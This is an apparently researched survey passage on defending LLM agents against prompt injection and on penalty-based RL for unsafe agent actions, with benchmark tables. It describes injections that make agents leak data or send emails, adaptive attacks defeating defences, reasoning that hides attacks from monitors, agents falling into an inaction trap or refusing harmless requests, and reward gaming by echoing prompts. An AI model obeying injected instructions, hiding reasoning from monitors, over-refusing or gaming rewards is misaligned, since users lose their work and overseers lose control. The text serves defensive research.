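The team traced much of the damage to the position of the injections. SecAlign always put them at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction. In an AgentDojo prompt, the last instruction is the user's, which comes after the system message. When a user asked an agent trained this way to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, the agent returned an empty message. Meta-SecAlign therefore puts about half of the injections at the start of the data. With the rest of the improved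 recipe held constant, this raised AgentDojo utility from 15.5% to 84.5%.

The other change is the source of the outputs. SecAlign used responses from an old OpenAI model, `text-davinci-003`, while Meta-SecAlign uses the undefended model to generate both outputs in each pair. The preferred output is its response to the user's request without the injection, and the rejected output is its response to the injected instruction alone. The table compares three sources of outputs for Llama-3.3-70B. InjecAgent is a benchmark of injected tool responses, and SEP consists of text tasks with an unrelated instruction planted in the data.

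| Outputs written by | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo attack success | InjecAgent attack success | SEP attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 84.5% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5 | 57.7% | 7.7% | 28.5% | 36.2% |
| `text-davinci-003` | 15.5% | 0% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Training on GPT-5's answers gave less security and less utility than training on Llama's, even though GPT-5 writes better answers. This agrees with the chat-model experiments in which a stronger model's preferred responses worked worst. But the comparison changes the preferred and rejected outputs at once, so it does not show which matters more. The rejected output is in the model's own style, but it answers the planted question in isolation, so it may differ from the mistake the model would make on finding that question in an email.

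The next table gives the main agent results for Llama-3.3-70B, all from fixed attacks.

| Measure | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo utility | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo utility under attack | 43.4% | 7.9% | 79.5% |
| AgentDojo attack success | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| WASP utility | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| WASP, agent begins to follow the attack | 20.2% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
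| WASP, attacker's goal achieved | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0% |
| InjecAgent attack success | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |

Only this base model showed a large rise in AgentDojo utility. Before training, it often failed to produce an executable tool call or repeated the same calls in a loop. Training removed both failures, and the team does not know why. On three other models, Meta-SecAlign lowered AgentDojo utility by one or two points. Qwen3.6-27B's utility, for example, fell from 89.7% to 87.6%, while attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

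On InjecAgent, about 13% of attacks on the 8B model succeeded before training, and none did afterwards. Other abilities changed little. Across eight utility benchmarks, the 70B model's largest loss was 2.7 points, on WASP. On graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 50.0% to 48.0%, and the 8B model's fell from 31.3% to 28.3%.

The team also checked whether the 70B model had just learned to skip anything that looks like an instruction. When asked to paraphrase imperative sentences without carrying them out, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model. This suggests that the 70B model had learned to treat instructions in data as text.

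Because the defence is a low-rank adapter, a developer can also weaken it after training by scaling down the correction it adds to the weights. In an earlier round of tests on AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time with the adapter off, 3.5% at half strength and 2.0% at full strength, so half the correction gave most of the protection.

### Where the fixed-attack figures mislead

The apparent hundredfold improvement on InjecAgent depends heavily on the test's format, which requires tool calls in a particular text layout. *Heads of Security* reproduced the test and reports that the 70B Meta-SecAlign model produced invalid output in 90–95% of the held-out cases. Invalid calls prevent the model from doing the user's work as well as from carrying out an attack.

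The team then let the model use its native tool-call format on 100 held-out cases. Attacks succeeded 5% of the time, against 16% for the undefended model. The earlier test also differed in its prompts and case selection, so its results are not directly comparable with these. Still, users of this model would probably see a reduction closer to threefold on such tasks.

Training on single exchanges also leaves agents open to attacks that take effect in a later turn. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested the 70B model in 2,002 AgentDojo episodes with real tool execution. The defence cut the success rate of ordinary injections from 18.7% to zero. A different type of fixed attack had a success rate of 0.0% in the turn that contained the injection but 11.8% in a later turn. SecAlign-style training teaches the model to distrust text in the data channel, but by the later turn the planted instruction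 is part of the conversation history and the newest message comes from the user.

### Against attackers who adapt

A fixed benchmark measures whether a defence stops attacks that already exist, but a real attacker can test the defended model and change the attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an adaptive attack raised the success rate against Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo from 2% to 96%.

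Later tests by the defence's own developers confirm that adaptive attacks often defeat it. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports a 94.0% attack success rate on SEP for Qwen3.6-27B trained with the recipe, under an adaptive attack called PISmith. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 78.8% on AgentDojo for a Meta-SecAlign model under the attack from *The Attacker Moves Second*. The current version of the *Meta-SecAlign* paper acknowledges that strong adaptive attacks still succeed.

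*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports much lower attack success rates for Meta-SecAlign, averaged over six adaptive attacks on AgentDojo. The table compares these results. The GCG figures come from the Meta-SecAlign team's own tests on text tasks.

| Adaptive test | Model | Undefended | With Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, average of six attacks | Llama-3.1-8B | about 14% | 5.0% |
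| AgentDojo, average of six attacks | Qwen3-4B | about 32% | 12.5% |
| Text tasks, GCG | Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 20.7% |
| Text tasks, GCG | Llama-3.3-70B | 98.1% | 47.1% |
| SEP, PISmith | Qwen3.6-27B | 97.9% | 94.0% |

Differences in attack strength, shown in the undefended column, explain much of the spread. The six attacks in the first two rows succeed against an undefended model in only about 14% or 32% of cases, so a low rate against the defended model is weak evidence of security. PISmith and GCG succeed against the undefended 27B and 70B models almost every time. An adaptive attack can still be weak, because "adaptive" describes only how the attacker prepares it.

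Results also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. The PISmith test allows ten per case and the AgentDojo test in *SecPO* allows 800 per task, and both count an attack as successful if any attempt works. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of working, an attack would succeed about 10% of the time with ten attempts and more than 99.9% of the time with 800. Real attempts are not independent, but a model that looks safe in a test with few attempts can still fail in one with many.

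The GCG results also show that the original claim of rates below 10% doesn't hold for all models. Meta-SecAlign tested GCG against models with the original SecAlign training, and the attack succeeded 28.8% of the time on the 8B model and 53.8% on the 70B model. These base models were newer than the ones in the 2024 tests, so the earlier measurements may still be accurate for the models they covered.

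### Scoring each token against the clean input

Peng and colleagues blame the failures on feedback that treats a whole response as one unit. Suppose the mailbox assistant writes a good summary and then sends the attacker's message. DPO labels whole responses, so this mixed one fits neither label. Reinforcement learning usually gives it a single score, which makes every token more likely or every token less likely, including those in the good summary.

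Their method, SecOPD, gives feedback on each token. Training begins with a request and its data, and a program makes a second copy of the data with an injection. The model in training, called the student, answers the injected version. A frozen copy of the initial model, called the teacher, then reads the clean version followed by the student's answer. It does not write an answer of its own. It only computes how probable each of the student's tokens would have been without the injection. The score for token $z_t$ is

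$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(z_t \mid x_{\text{clean}}, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x_{\text{inj}}, z_{<t})$$

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. Suppose the student gives a word in the summary a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.8. The word's score is $\log(0.8/0.6)=0.29$, so training makes it slightly more likely. If the student gives a probability of 0.3 to the token that opens the `send_email` call and the teacher gives it 0.001, the score is $-5.7$ and training makes the token much less likely. The summary and the call get opposite feedback even though they are in the same response.

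Training needs no labelled rejected outputs, because comparison with the clean input identifies the tokens that the injection made more likely. When the student's probability for the call has fallen to the teacher's 0.001, the score is zero and training stops lowering it. If the user had asked for an email, the teacher would give the call a high probability and training would not suppress it.

The method may correct some parts of a harmful call only weakly, because the teacher's predictions depend on the student's earlier tokens. Once the student has opened a harmful call, the teacher may assign a high probability to some of the tokens that follow. The correction should therefore be strongest where the response first departs from the user's task. The student also gets little training on rare mistakes, because the teacher can score a harmful call only after it appears in the student's answer.

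Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 19,000 ordinary text examples with simple planted instructions. They compared SecOPD with Meta-SecAlign and with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each sampled response relative to others for the same input. The GRPO baseline used a judge model to decide whether a response had followed the injection, and clean examples to keep the model close to its initial behaviour. The table shows attack success.

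| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | GRPO | SecOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, fixed | 99.4% | 28.9% | 15.0% | 1.3% |
| SEP, basic adaptive | 99.0% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| SEP, PISmith adaptive | 97.9% | 94.0% | 61.2% | 9.0% |
| AgentDojo, fixed | 26.7% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 4.7% |

SecOPD is far ahead in the PISmith row. The researchers trained a separate attacker against each model, so SecOPD did not benefit from facing an attack designed for another defence. In one example, when asked to explain biodiversity, Meta-SecAlign and GRPO gave a good explanation and then added a planted sentence about winter, while SecOPD gave only the explanation.

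These are text tasks, though, and most of the injections ask for something harmless. The scoring is also conservative about counting successes, because all six judge calls must agree that an attack worked. A human check of 300 outputs found no scoring errors, but those outputs came from fixed attacks rather than PISmith. The same scoring rule applied to all four models, so it is unlikely to explain the 85-point gap.

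The results for agents are much less impressive. On AgentDojo, SecOPD's rate is 4.7% and Meta-SecAlign's is 5.5%, a difference of only about eight cases out of 949, and GRPO has the lowest rate. The next table adds utility, and its last column is the average over seven benchmarks, including AgentDojo, run without attacks.

| Training | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo utility under attack | Average utility |
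|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.8% | 74.0% | 88.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 92.8% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| GRPO | 82.5% | 79.2% | 83.1% |
| SecOPD | 90.7% | 79.8% | 88.1% |

SecOPD preserves utility well when there is no attack. Under attack, its completion rate for users' tasks is 10.9 percentage points lower than Meta-SecAlign's, while attacks succeed against both at almost the same rate. The difference in task completion is largest in the Slack tasks, where SecOPD completed 50.5% and Meta-SecAlign completed 69.5%. Attacks in those tasks succeeded 24.8% of the time against SecOPD and 31.4% against Meta-SecAlign. In the travel tasks, 6.4% of attacks succeeded against SecOPD and none succeeded against Meta-SecAlign.

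All the AgentDojo figures in this comparison come from a fixed attack. They show that training on text carries over to tool use, but not that SecOPD's resistance to adaptive attacks does.

SecOPD trains the model to reason and respond as if the injection were absent, so another side effect is that the model's written reasoning doesn't mention the attack. Peng and colleagues point out that this could make attacks harder to detect for a monitor that reads the reasoning.

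### Was feedback on whole responses the weakness?

The GRPO result is the most direct support for Peng and colleagues' explanation. Like SecOPD, GRPO trains on the model's own responses, but it gives each response a single score, and PISmith still beat the GRPO-trained model 61.2% of the time. But the two runs also differed in their mix of injections and their training signal, since GRPO used a judge's verdict and SecOPD used the initial model's probabilities.

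*SecPO* (October 2026) is a strong counterexample because it keeps a DPO-style loss on whole responses and still resists adaptive attacks. The paper attributes Meta-SecAlign's vulnerability to two other features, its training on weak attacks and its reference model. DPO compares the model being trained with the initial model's behaviour on the injected input, where the initial model often obeys the attacker.

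SecPO uses the initial model's behaviour on the clean input instead. The loss is otherwise the same as DPO's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x_{\text{clean}})} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x_{\text{clean}})}\right]\right)$$

The reasoning is that an ideal defended model would respond to the injected email exactly as the initial model responds to the clean one. No such ideal model exists, but the developer has both the initial model and the clean email during training, so they can easily compute the probabilities the ideal model would give.

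The change affects how long training keeps pushing. Let $\Delta$ measure how far the injection shifts the initial model towards the rejected output:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x_{\text{inj}})} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x_{\text{clean}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x_{\text{clean}})}$$

If $m$ is DPO's margin for a pair, SecPO's margin is $m-\beta\Delta$. The two losses have gradients in the same direction for each pair, but the gradient's weight is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$ in DPO and $\sigma(\beta\Delta-m)$ in SecPO.

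Suppose that, given the injected email, the initial model assigns a log-probability of $-20$ to the harmful call and $-30$ to the summary. Given the clean email, it assigns $-80$ and $-25$. Then $\Delta = 10+55 = 65$, and with $\beta=0.1$ the shift is 6.5. At the start, DPO's weight is 0.5 and SecPO's is nearly 1. By the time DPO's margin has reached 6.5, its weight has dropped to 0.0015, while SecPO's is still 0.5. For a pair that the injection doesn't affect, $\Delta$ is zero and the two losses are identical. SecPO's weight therefore stays high for longest on the examples where the injection had the most influence.

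On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the average log-probability of the rejected outputs to about $-400$ and SecPO lowered it to about $-700$. The further drop makes the model safer only if it carries over to new attacks and to other ways of obeying them, since an output with a probability of $e^{-400}$ will never appear anyway.

The other part of the method is adversarial training. For each training example, an automated search generates 240 injections against the model, and training uses the strongest. With the ordinary DPO loss, which gives no feedback on individual tokens, this cut attack success by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with Meta-SecAlign, depending on which of three adaptive attacks the team used. Replacing the DPO loss with SecPO's cut it by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

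With both changes, Qwen3.6-27B had an attack success rate of 8.8% on AgentDojo under an adaptive attack with 800 attempts per task, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. Its highest rate under any of the three adaptive attacks was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. Chen and colleagues found no noticeable loss of utility for the SecPO model on nine benchmarks without attacks. Their AgentDojo result is stronger evidence for agents than SecOPD's, because the attack is adaptive and succeeds only if the model takes a harmful action through a tool.

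Feedback on whole responses therefore does not fully explain why Meta-SecAlign failed. Neither do weak training attacks, since SecOPD used simple planted instructions and still reduced PISmith's success to 9.0%. Both newer methods compare the model's behaviour on the injected input with the initial model's behaviour on the clean input. Meta-SecAlign's loss does not include this comparison, which may matter more. A cleaner test of token-level feedback would sum SecOPD's scores over each response and give every token the total, leaving everything else unchanged.

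The same lead researcher worked on SecAlign, Meta-SecAlign and SecPO and jointly supervised SecOPD, so the group had little reason to make Meta-SecAlign look worse than it was. Tests by outside attackers would still be more convincing. Meta-SecAlign looked secure until someone attacked it with a stronger method.

### Redirecting the model's activations

Training can use the clean input as a guide without penalising a rejected output. *Weight-Level Defenses Improve LLM Agent Adversarial Robustness* introduces ALICE, which trains a low-rank adapter on pairs of agent runs, one with an attack and one without. When an injection is present, the adapter shifts the activations for the model's response back towards the user's original task. Activations are the internal numbers that a model computes as it processes text.

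The researchers tested ALICE on Llama-3.3-70B with 13 attacks across AgentDojo's four task groups. Average attack success fell from 14.04% to 0.31%. Utility under attack was 41.7%, compared with 43.9% for the undefended model, and the defence did not add to the cost of running the agent. The recipe also transferred to five other Llama and Qwen models.

On a fixed set of attacks, ALICE's 0.31% attack success rate is at least as good as Meta-SecAlign's 1.9% on the same base model. Meta-SecAlign had much higher utility under attack, 79.5%, but its training had also fixed the base model's trouble with tool calls. The two tests used different attacks, so a close ranking would mean little. ALICE's result does show that low attack success on AgentDojo is possible without penalising a rejected output. Meta-SecAlign's history is a reason not to infer from the 0.31% how well ALICE would resist an attacker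 who optimises against it.

### Google's adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5. The team first generated conversations in which an agent uses tools such as email and can access private information. They then used automated attacks on the model to find injections that made it leak this information.

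The team needed a safe response to train on for each successful injection. They added a warning to the prompt, let the model answer again and kept the answers that resisted the attack. Another model filtered out answers in which the agent no longer did what the user had asked. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining answers taught the model to respond this way without the warning. The safe responses stayed close to the model's usual style, which the team wanted in order to protect its general quality.

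The supervised stage of Gemini's training used no rejected outputs. Google also used reinforcement learning, but its report does not describe the rewards. Reinforcement learning usually makes low-scoring responses less likely, so this stage may have penalised bad outputs.

The team tested both models on 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5, but they had not been adapted to the newer model. The team then optimised new attacks against Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often each attack made the agent leak passport details through an email or a calendar event.

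| Leak through | Adaptive attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar event | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar event | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar event | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell by about 47 percentage points. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. TAP's success fell by nearly half for email and hardly at all for the calendar, although Beam Search failed on both. Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

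The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was generally more capable than Gemini 2.0. The researchers suspect that this greater capability made the natural-language attacks more effective and hid some of the training's benefit. Gemini 2.5's general quality did not visibly suffer, and it matched other leading models on a public chat leaderboard at launch.

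Warning the model in its prompt not to reveal private information cut TAP's success in the calendar test from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning reduced it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in this test came from the warning, not the training. But a blanket warning is a problem when users want an agent to share private details with someone they trust.

### Commercial models in outside tests

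Google's figures cover a model from 2025. The Meta-SecAlign paper also tested several commercial models, without access to their internals, using fixed attacks placed in tool output. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, resisted the attacks well in agent tasks but not in text tasks.

| Model | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo attack success | InjecAgent attack success | SEP attack success |
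|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.4% | 20.4% | 22.7% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5 | 80.4% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.9% | 27.9% | 0.1% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8% | 2.3% | 0.2% | 74.6% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 84.5% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

GPT-5 followed more than half of the injections on SEP but almost none on AgentDojo. This may be because its developers concentrated on preventing harmful tool calls, whereas the SEP instructions are mostly harmless, such as answering an extra question. The AgentDojo results matter more to an agent's users. But a model that readily obeys harmless instructions in its data has not learned to separate instructions from data in general, and an attacker might be able to make a harmful request look harmless.

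These tests cannot show how much training contributed, because commercial services may combine a trained model with filters and other safeguards. OpenAI has described one part of its approach, called the instruction hierarchy, in which models are trained to prioritise system and user messages over tool outputs. According to Chen and colleagues, this training does not use undesirable outputs to teach resistance to injections. GPT-4o mini, which was trained this way, followed 1% of the injections in their fixed test.

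On AgentDojo, under adaptive attack with 800 attempts per task, the 27B SecPO model was about as secure as GPT-5.5, which has several proprietary defences and which the SecPO team estimates is at least a hundred times larger. This suggests that training can give even a fairly small open model much of the protection of a commercial system. A persistent attacker still succeeds against both models in a noticeable share of cases.

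## Can penalties stop unsafe actions that no attacker asked for?

An agent can do harm without any attacker. A user with a full disk might ask it to delete as many files as possible, and it might delete files the user needs. Or a user might ask for something harmful, which the agent should refuse. Neither case has an attack that can be removed from the input to show what the agent should have done, so a developer has to decide which actions are unsafe and build that decision into training. In tests on small models, penalties for specific, checkable actions have sharply reduced unsafe behaviour, but a badly designed penalty can teach an agent to do nothing.

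### A penalty inside the reward

In reinforcement learning with GRPO, the baseline in the SecOPD comparison, a run's advantage is its score minus the average for several runs of the same task. The simplest way to add a penalty is to subtract a fixed amount $\lambda$ for each forbidden action:

$$R = O - \lambda n$$

Here $O$ is 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 if it did not, and $n$ is the number of forbidden actions it took. Suppose the agent attempts the disk task four times and is forbidden to delete a folder it has not opened. With $\lambda=0.5$, the advantages are as follows.

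| What the agent did | Advantage from outcome only | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Checked a folder, deleted it and freed enough space | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Deleted an unopened folder and freed enough space | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| Checked the folders and gave up | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Deleted an unopened folder but freed too little space | −0.50 | −0.75 |

Outcome-only training treats the two successful runs as equally good. The penalty ranks the run that succeeded by deleting an unopened folder below the other, but its advantage is still positive, so training still reinforces the deletion. With $\lambda=1$, that run's advantage would be zero.

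The penalty matters most when all runs have the same outcome. If all four succeed, or all four fail, every outcome-only advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, express this as a variance. If $\Phi$ scores the agent's conduct along the way and $\beta$ is its weight, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(O+\beta\Phi) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi)$$

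When all outcomes are equal, only $\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)$ remains, so a penalty can still teach the agent something as long as some runs broke the rule and others didn't.

### Separate scores for path and outcome

Li and Shi's motivating example is an agent that phones companies on a customer's behalf. It might settle a billing dispute by calling outside business hours or by skipping a required identity check, and an outcome score would count either as a success. (Li works at Pine AI, which sells such an agent.)

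The RLVP method scores an agent's actions separately from the outcome. A rule engine, an ordinary program with no language model, checks each action against the state of the environment just before the action. If the action breaks a rule, its tokens receive a penalty of $-\lambda$. If it meets an outstanding requirement, such as looking up a record before changing it, its tokens receive a credit of $+\beta$. The outcome score applies to the whole run. RLVP normalises the two scores separately before combining them, so that neither dominates.

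In the disk example, only the tokens that delete the unopened folder would receive the penalty. The harmless steps before the deletion would still benefit from the successful outcome. This avoids rejecting a whole run for one bad step.

Li and Shi first tested the method on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. The rules required the agent to check preconditions before acting, to read data before changing it, and not to repeat a request that had just been refused. Agents trained only on outcomes solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every run. With RLVP, models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters broke no rules in nearly all runs, and their success rate stayed high.

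They then trained Qwen3-4B on TerminalBench, where an agent runs real shell commands in an isolated container. The rules penalised destructive commands, such as force-deleting a directory or dropping a database. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Measure | Outcome only | RLVP |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per run | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per run | about 4 | about 13 |

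Violations fell by a factor of 5.6, and not because the agent did less. The difference in tasks solved is within the variation between training runs. But the agent failed about nine tasks in ten with either method, so the experiment can't show whether a capable agent would keep its success rate under the same penalty. Li and Shi acknowledge this limitation. They also disclose that a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction, which makes independent replication more important than usual.

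In another test, on software repair, an eight-billion-parameter agent fixed essentially no bugs with either method. Outcome-only training left its behaviour unchanged, as the variance formula predicts, at about 1.5 productive actions per run. With path scores, productive actions rose to 6.5 in one training run and 11.4 in another, while untested edits and repeated errors became rarer. Part of the rise occurs because the method gives credit for productive actions, but the agent received no credit for avoiding the errors.

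### How a penalty teaches an agent to do nothing

Suppose an agent solves a task 80% of the time if it breaks a rule, 50% of the time if it follows the rule, and never if it does nothing. With a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of $\lambda$ for breaking the rule, the expected scores are $0.8-\lambda$, $0.5$ and $0$. Any penalty above 0.3 makes following the rule the best choice.

But an agent in training may not have found a way to solve the task without breaking the rule. Breaking the rule then earns it $0.8-\lambda$ and doing nothing earns $0$, so a penalty above 0.8 makes doing nothing the better option. If the task is so hard that even breaking the rule never solves it, any penalty has this effect.

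Li and Shi call this the inaction trap, and they offer four design rules for avoiding it:

- Penalise specific bad actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress. The easiest way to take no unproductive steps is to take no steps.
- Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, and never train on a penalty alone.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the corresponding good action, so that the agent gains something by complying even when it fails the task.
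- Make sure the agent can find the good action during training, and that it can't earn the credit or avoid the penalty by a trick.

The clearest evidence against training on a penalty alone comes from theorem proving, where a program checks each step of a proof. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model with five different signals, three times each. When the only signal was a penalty for faulty steps, success fell to almost zero in every run, because the model could avoid the penalty by attempting nothing. The three signals without a penalty worked in every run. Combining the penalty with a credit for progress failed twice and reached perfect success once, so adding a credit does not reliably prevent the failure.

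A different experiment shows why the agent must be able to find the correct action. To write to a protected file, the agent first had to read an access-control file and request access. If it skipped either step, the write appeared to succeed but did nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even when the prompt stated the rule, so every method based on rewards alone failed completely because there was no correct action to reward. After a single demonstration, the agent solved new tasks of this kind perfectly. The same problem could arise with an agent that should ask its user before acting, since a reward for asking has no effect if the agent never asks.

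Results on τ-bench, a benchmark of airline customer service, fit less well with the paper's main claim. The earlier tests used rules that did not affect whether the agent solved the task, and complying with them had little downside. On τ-bench, general rules of that kind led the agent into the inaction trap within a few updates, because it could satisfy a rule such as "confirm before calling" by never making the risky calls.

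The collapse did not occur with rules taken from the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, or with rules against forbidden changes, such as modifying a basic-economy booking. But no set of rules did better on average than outcome-only training. With the rules against forbidden changes, the reward rose from 0.10 to 0.35 during training, compared with 0.09 to 0.50 for outcome-only training. A penalty that is harmless in one environment can therefore reduce performance in another, so a developer would need to test it in each new setting.

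In a customer-service test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, penalties from the rule engine left 0.38 violations per run, compared with 0.94 when the model judged its own actions. The model detected every violation, and about 94% of the actions it flagged were violations, but Li and Shi attribute the higher rate to the few it flagged wrongly. With the rule engine, the average success rate was 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one perfect training run and two complete failures would give. The test is therefore weak evidence that either version can teach the task.

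### When penalties outweigh the reward

Several moderate penalties can also add up to one that is too large. *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) describes an example from outside agent safety, in which a model with half a billion parameters was trained to write social-media posts and rewarded when they resembled popular past posts. Typical rewards were between 0.1 and 0.8, but separate penalties for echoing the prompt, repetition, lack of variety, suspicious patterns and empty output could total 0.85.

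The model responded by echoing simple, familiar text, including its own instructions. This is unsurprising because a dull post can have a higher expected score than an original one. If an original post earns 0.5 but has an even chance of incurring the full penalty, its expected score is $0.5-0.425=0.075$, which is lower than the score of a dull post that reliably earns 0.1.

In an early training run, all eight posts in each batch eventually became identical. Every advantage was then zero, so training could not restore the variety.

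Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60–75% and recommend keeping the combined maximum below half of a typical reward. Their evidence is informal, and their figures are inconsistent. The penalties they list total 0.85 to 1.0, but the same passage later gives 0.85 as the maximum *after* the cut, down from 2.8.

The recommended limit would also be too low for some safety rules. In the disk example, a penalty of half the reward still left the successful but destructive run with a positive advantage. Penalising only the tokens of the bad action, as RLVP does, at least lets a developer use a strong penalty without discouraging the harmless steps around it.

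### Ranking whole runs

Some unsafe behaviour is hard to capture in a rule. For example, whether an agent should post a video depends on whether the video is meant to deceive people. MOSAIC, the method introduced in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, leaves such decisions to a judge model that compares whole runs.

At each step, the agent writes a plan and can add a safety check, in which it considers possible harm, permissions and whether the action is reversible. It then calls a tool, gives an answer or calls a refusal tool that ends the run. It can also stop to ask the user for clarification.

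For each training task, the agent produces four runs and the judge compares every pair. A run gets 1 point for each win and 0.5 for each tie, so its score is between 0 and 3. The total reward also includes up to 2 points for correct formatting and a deduction for turns longer than 400 tokens. GRPO then compares the totals, so if the four runs score 3, 2, 1 and 0 and are otherwise equal, the last two have negative advantages and act as rejected outputs, even though nobody has defined a forbidden action.

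The team trained three open-weight models on about 2,000 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench and tested them on other benchmarks. AgentHarm pairs harmful requests with similar harmless ones. The table also shows how often indirect injections succeeded on ASB and how many ASB tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm harm score | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
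| Harmful requests refused | 74% → 87% | 86% → 89% | 94% → 88% |
| Harmless requests refused | 13% → 15% | 13% → 23% | 43% → 19% |
| ASB indirect injections that succeeded | 40% → 33% | 46% → 43% | 28% → 39% |
| ASB tasks completed without attack | 90% → 84% | 44% → 85% | 78% → 91% |

MOSAIC made Qwen2.5 safer, but it made Phi-4 more useful and less safe. The researchers describe this as correcting each model's main weakness. A simpler description is that training moved all three models to about the same balance between helping and refusing. Afterwards, they refused 87–89% of harmful requests and 15–23% of harmless ones. This balance probably comes from the judge's instructions to prefer helpful completion over refusal in borderline cases.

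The explicit safety check also does not fully explain the results. On AgentHarm, Qwen2.5 used it in 72% of turns after training, but Qwen3 used it in only 0.1%. Qwen3 improved mainly because it stopped getting stuck in long reasoning, and on harmless AgentHarm tasks its average turn shrank from 1,172 tokens to 262.

For Qwen2.5, the check did seem to help. A version trained without it refused 59% of harmful requests, compared with 87% for the full method.

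To test whether comparing runs helps, the researchers also trained Qwen2.5 with a judge that assessed each run separately. This version refused 79% of harmful requests, and indirect injections succeeded against it 44% of the time, more often than before training. But this judge could only label a run "appropriate" or "inappropriate". With only two labels, all four runs will often receive the same one and provide no safety signal. A judge that scored each run on a finer scale would have been a fairer comparison.

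MOSAIC's safety gains also extended to privacy. On PrivacyLens, which tests whether agents reveal sensitive information, the share of runs with leaks fell from 32% to 26% for Qwen2.5 and from 38% to 32% for Phi-4. Helpfulness rose slightly for Qwen2.5 but fell from 0.87 to 0.76 for Phi-4.

There is less evidence that the agents learned to ask for clarification. None of the safety measures counts such requests. The closest test is a set of function-calling tasks in which the agent must notice that a required detail is missing and request it. Qwen2.5's accuracy on these tasks rose only from 12% to 14%.

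Prompting alone can also produce large changes. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the same safety check and refusal tool without training it, the share of harmful requests it refused rose from 0% to 92%. It then also refused 19% of harmless requests, about the same share as the trained Phi-4.

### Does safety training survive later training?

Developers often train a model in several stages, and a later stage could undo an earlier one. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested this with DPO on ToolEmu, the simulated environment that Bonagiri and colleagues used to study quitting. (An earlier version of the title said "Persists" without the "May".)

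In one ToolEmu task, a user says a patient needs a larger dose of the diabetes drug metformin but does not say how much. Qwen2.5-7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record, which scored 1 out of 3 for safety and 3 out of 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, the model asked for the dose instead, which scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

The open-weight models were unsafe from the start, because they usually acted at the first opportunity. Plaut had expected them to behave safely at first and then lose that safety through helpfulness training. The table gives ToolEmu scores before any of Plaut's training. In each cell, the first score is from Qwen3-32B as evaluator and the second is from GPT-5 mini.

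| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.39 / 0.90 | 2.25 / 2.06 |
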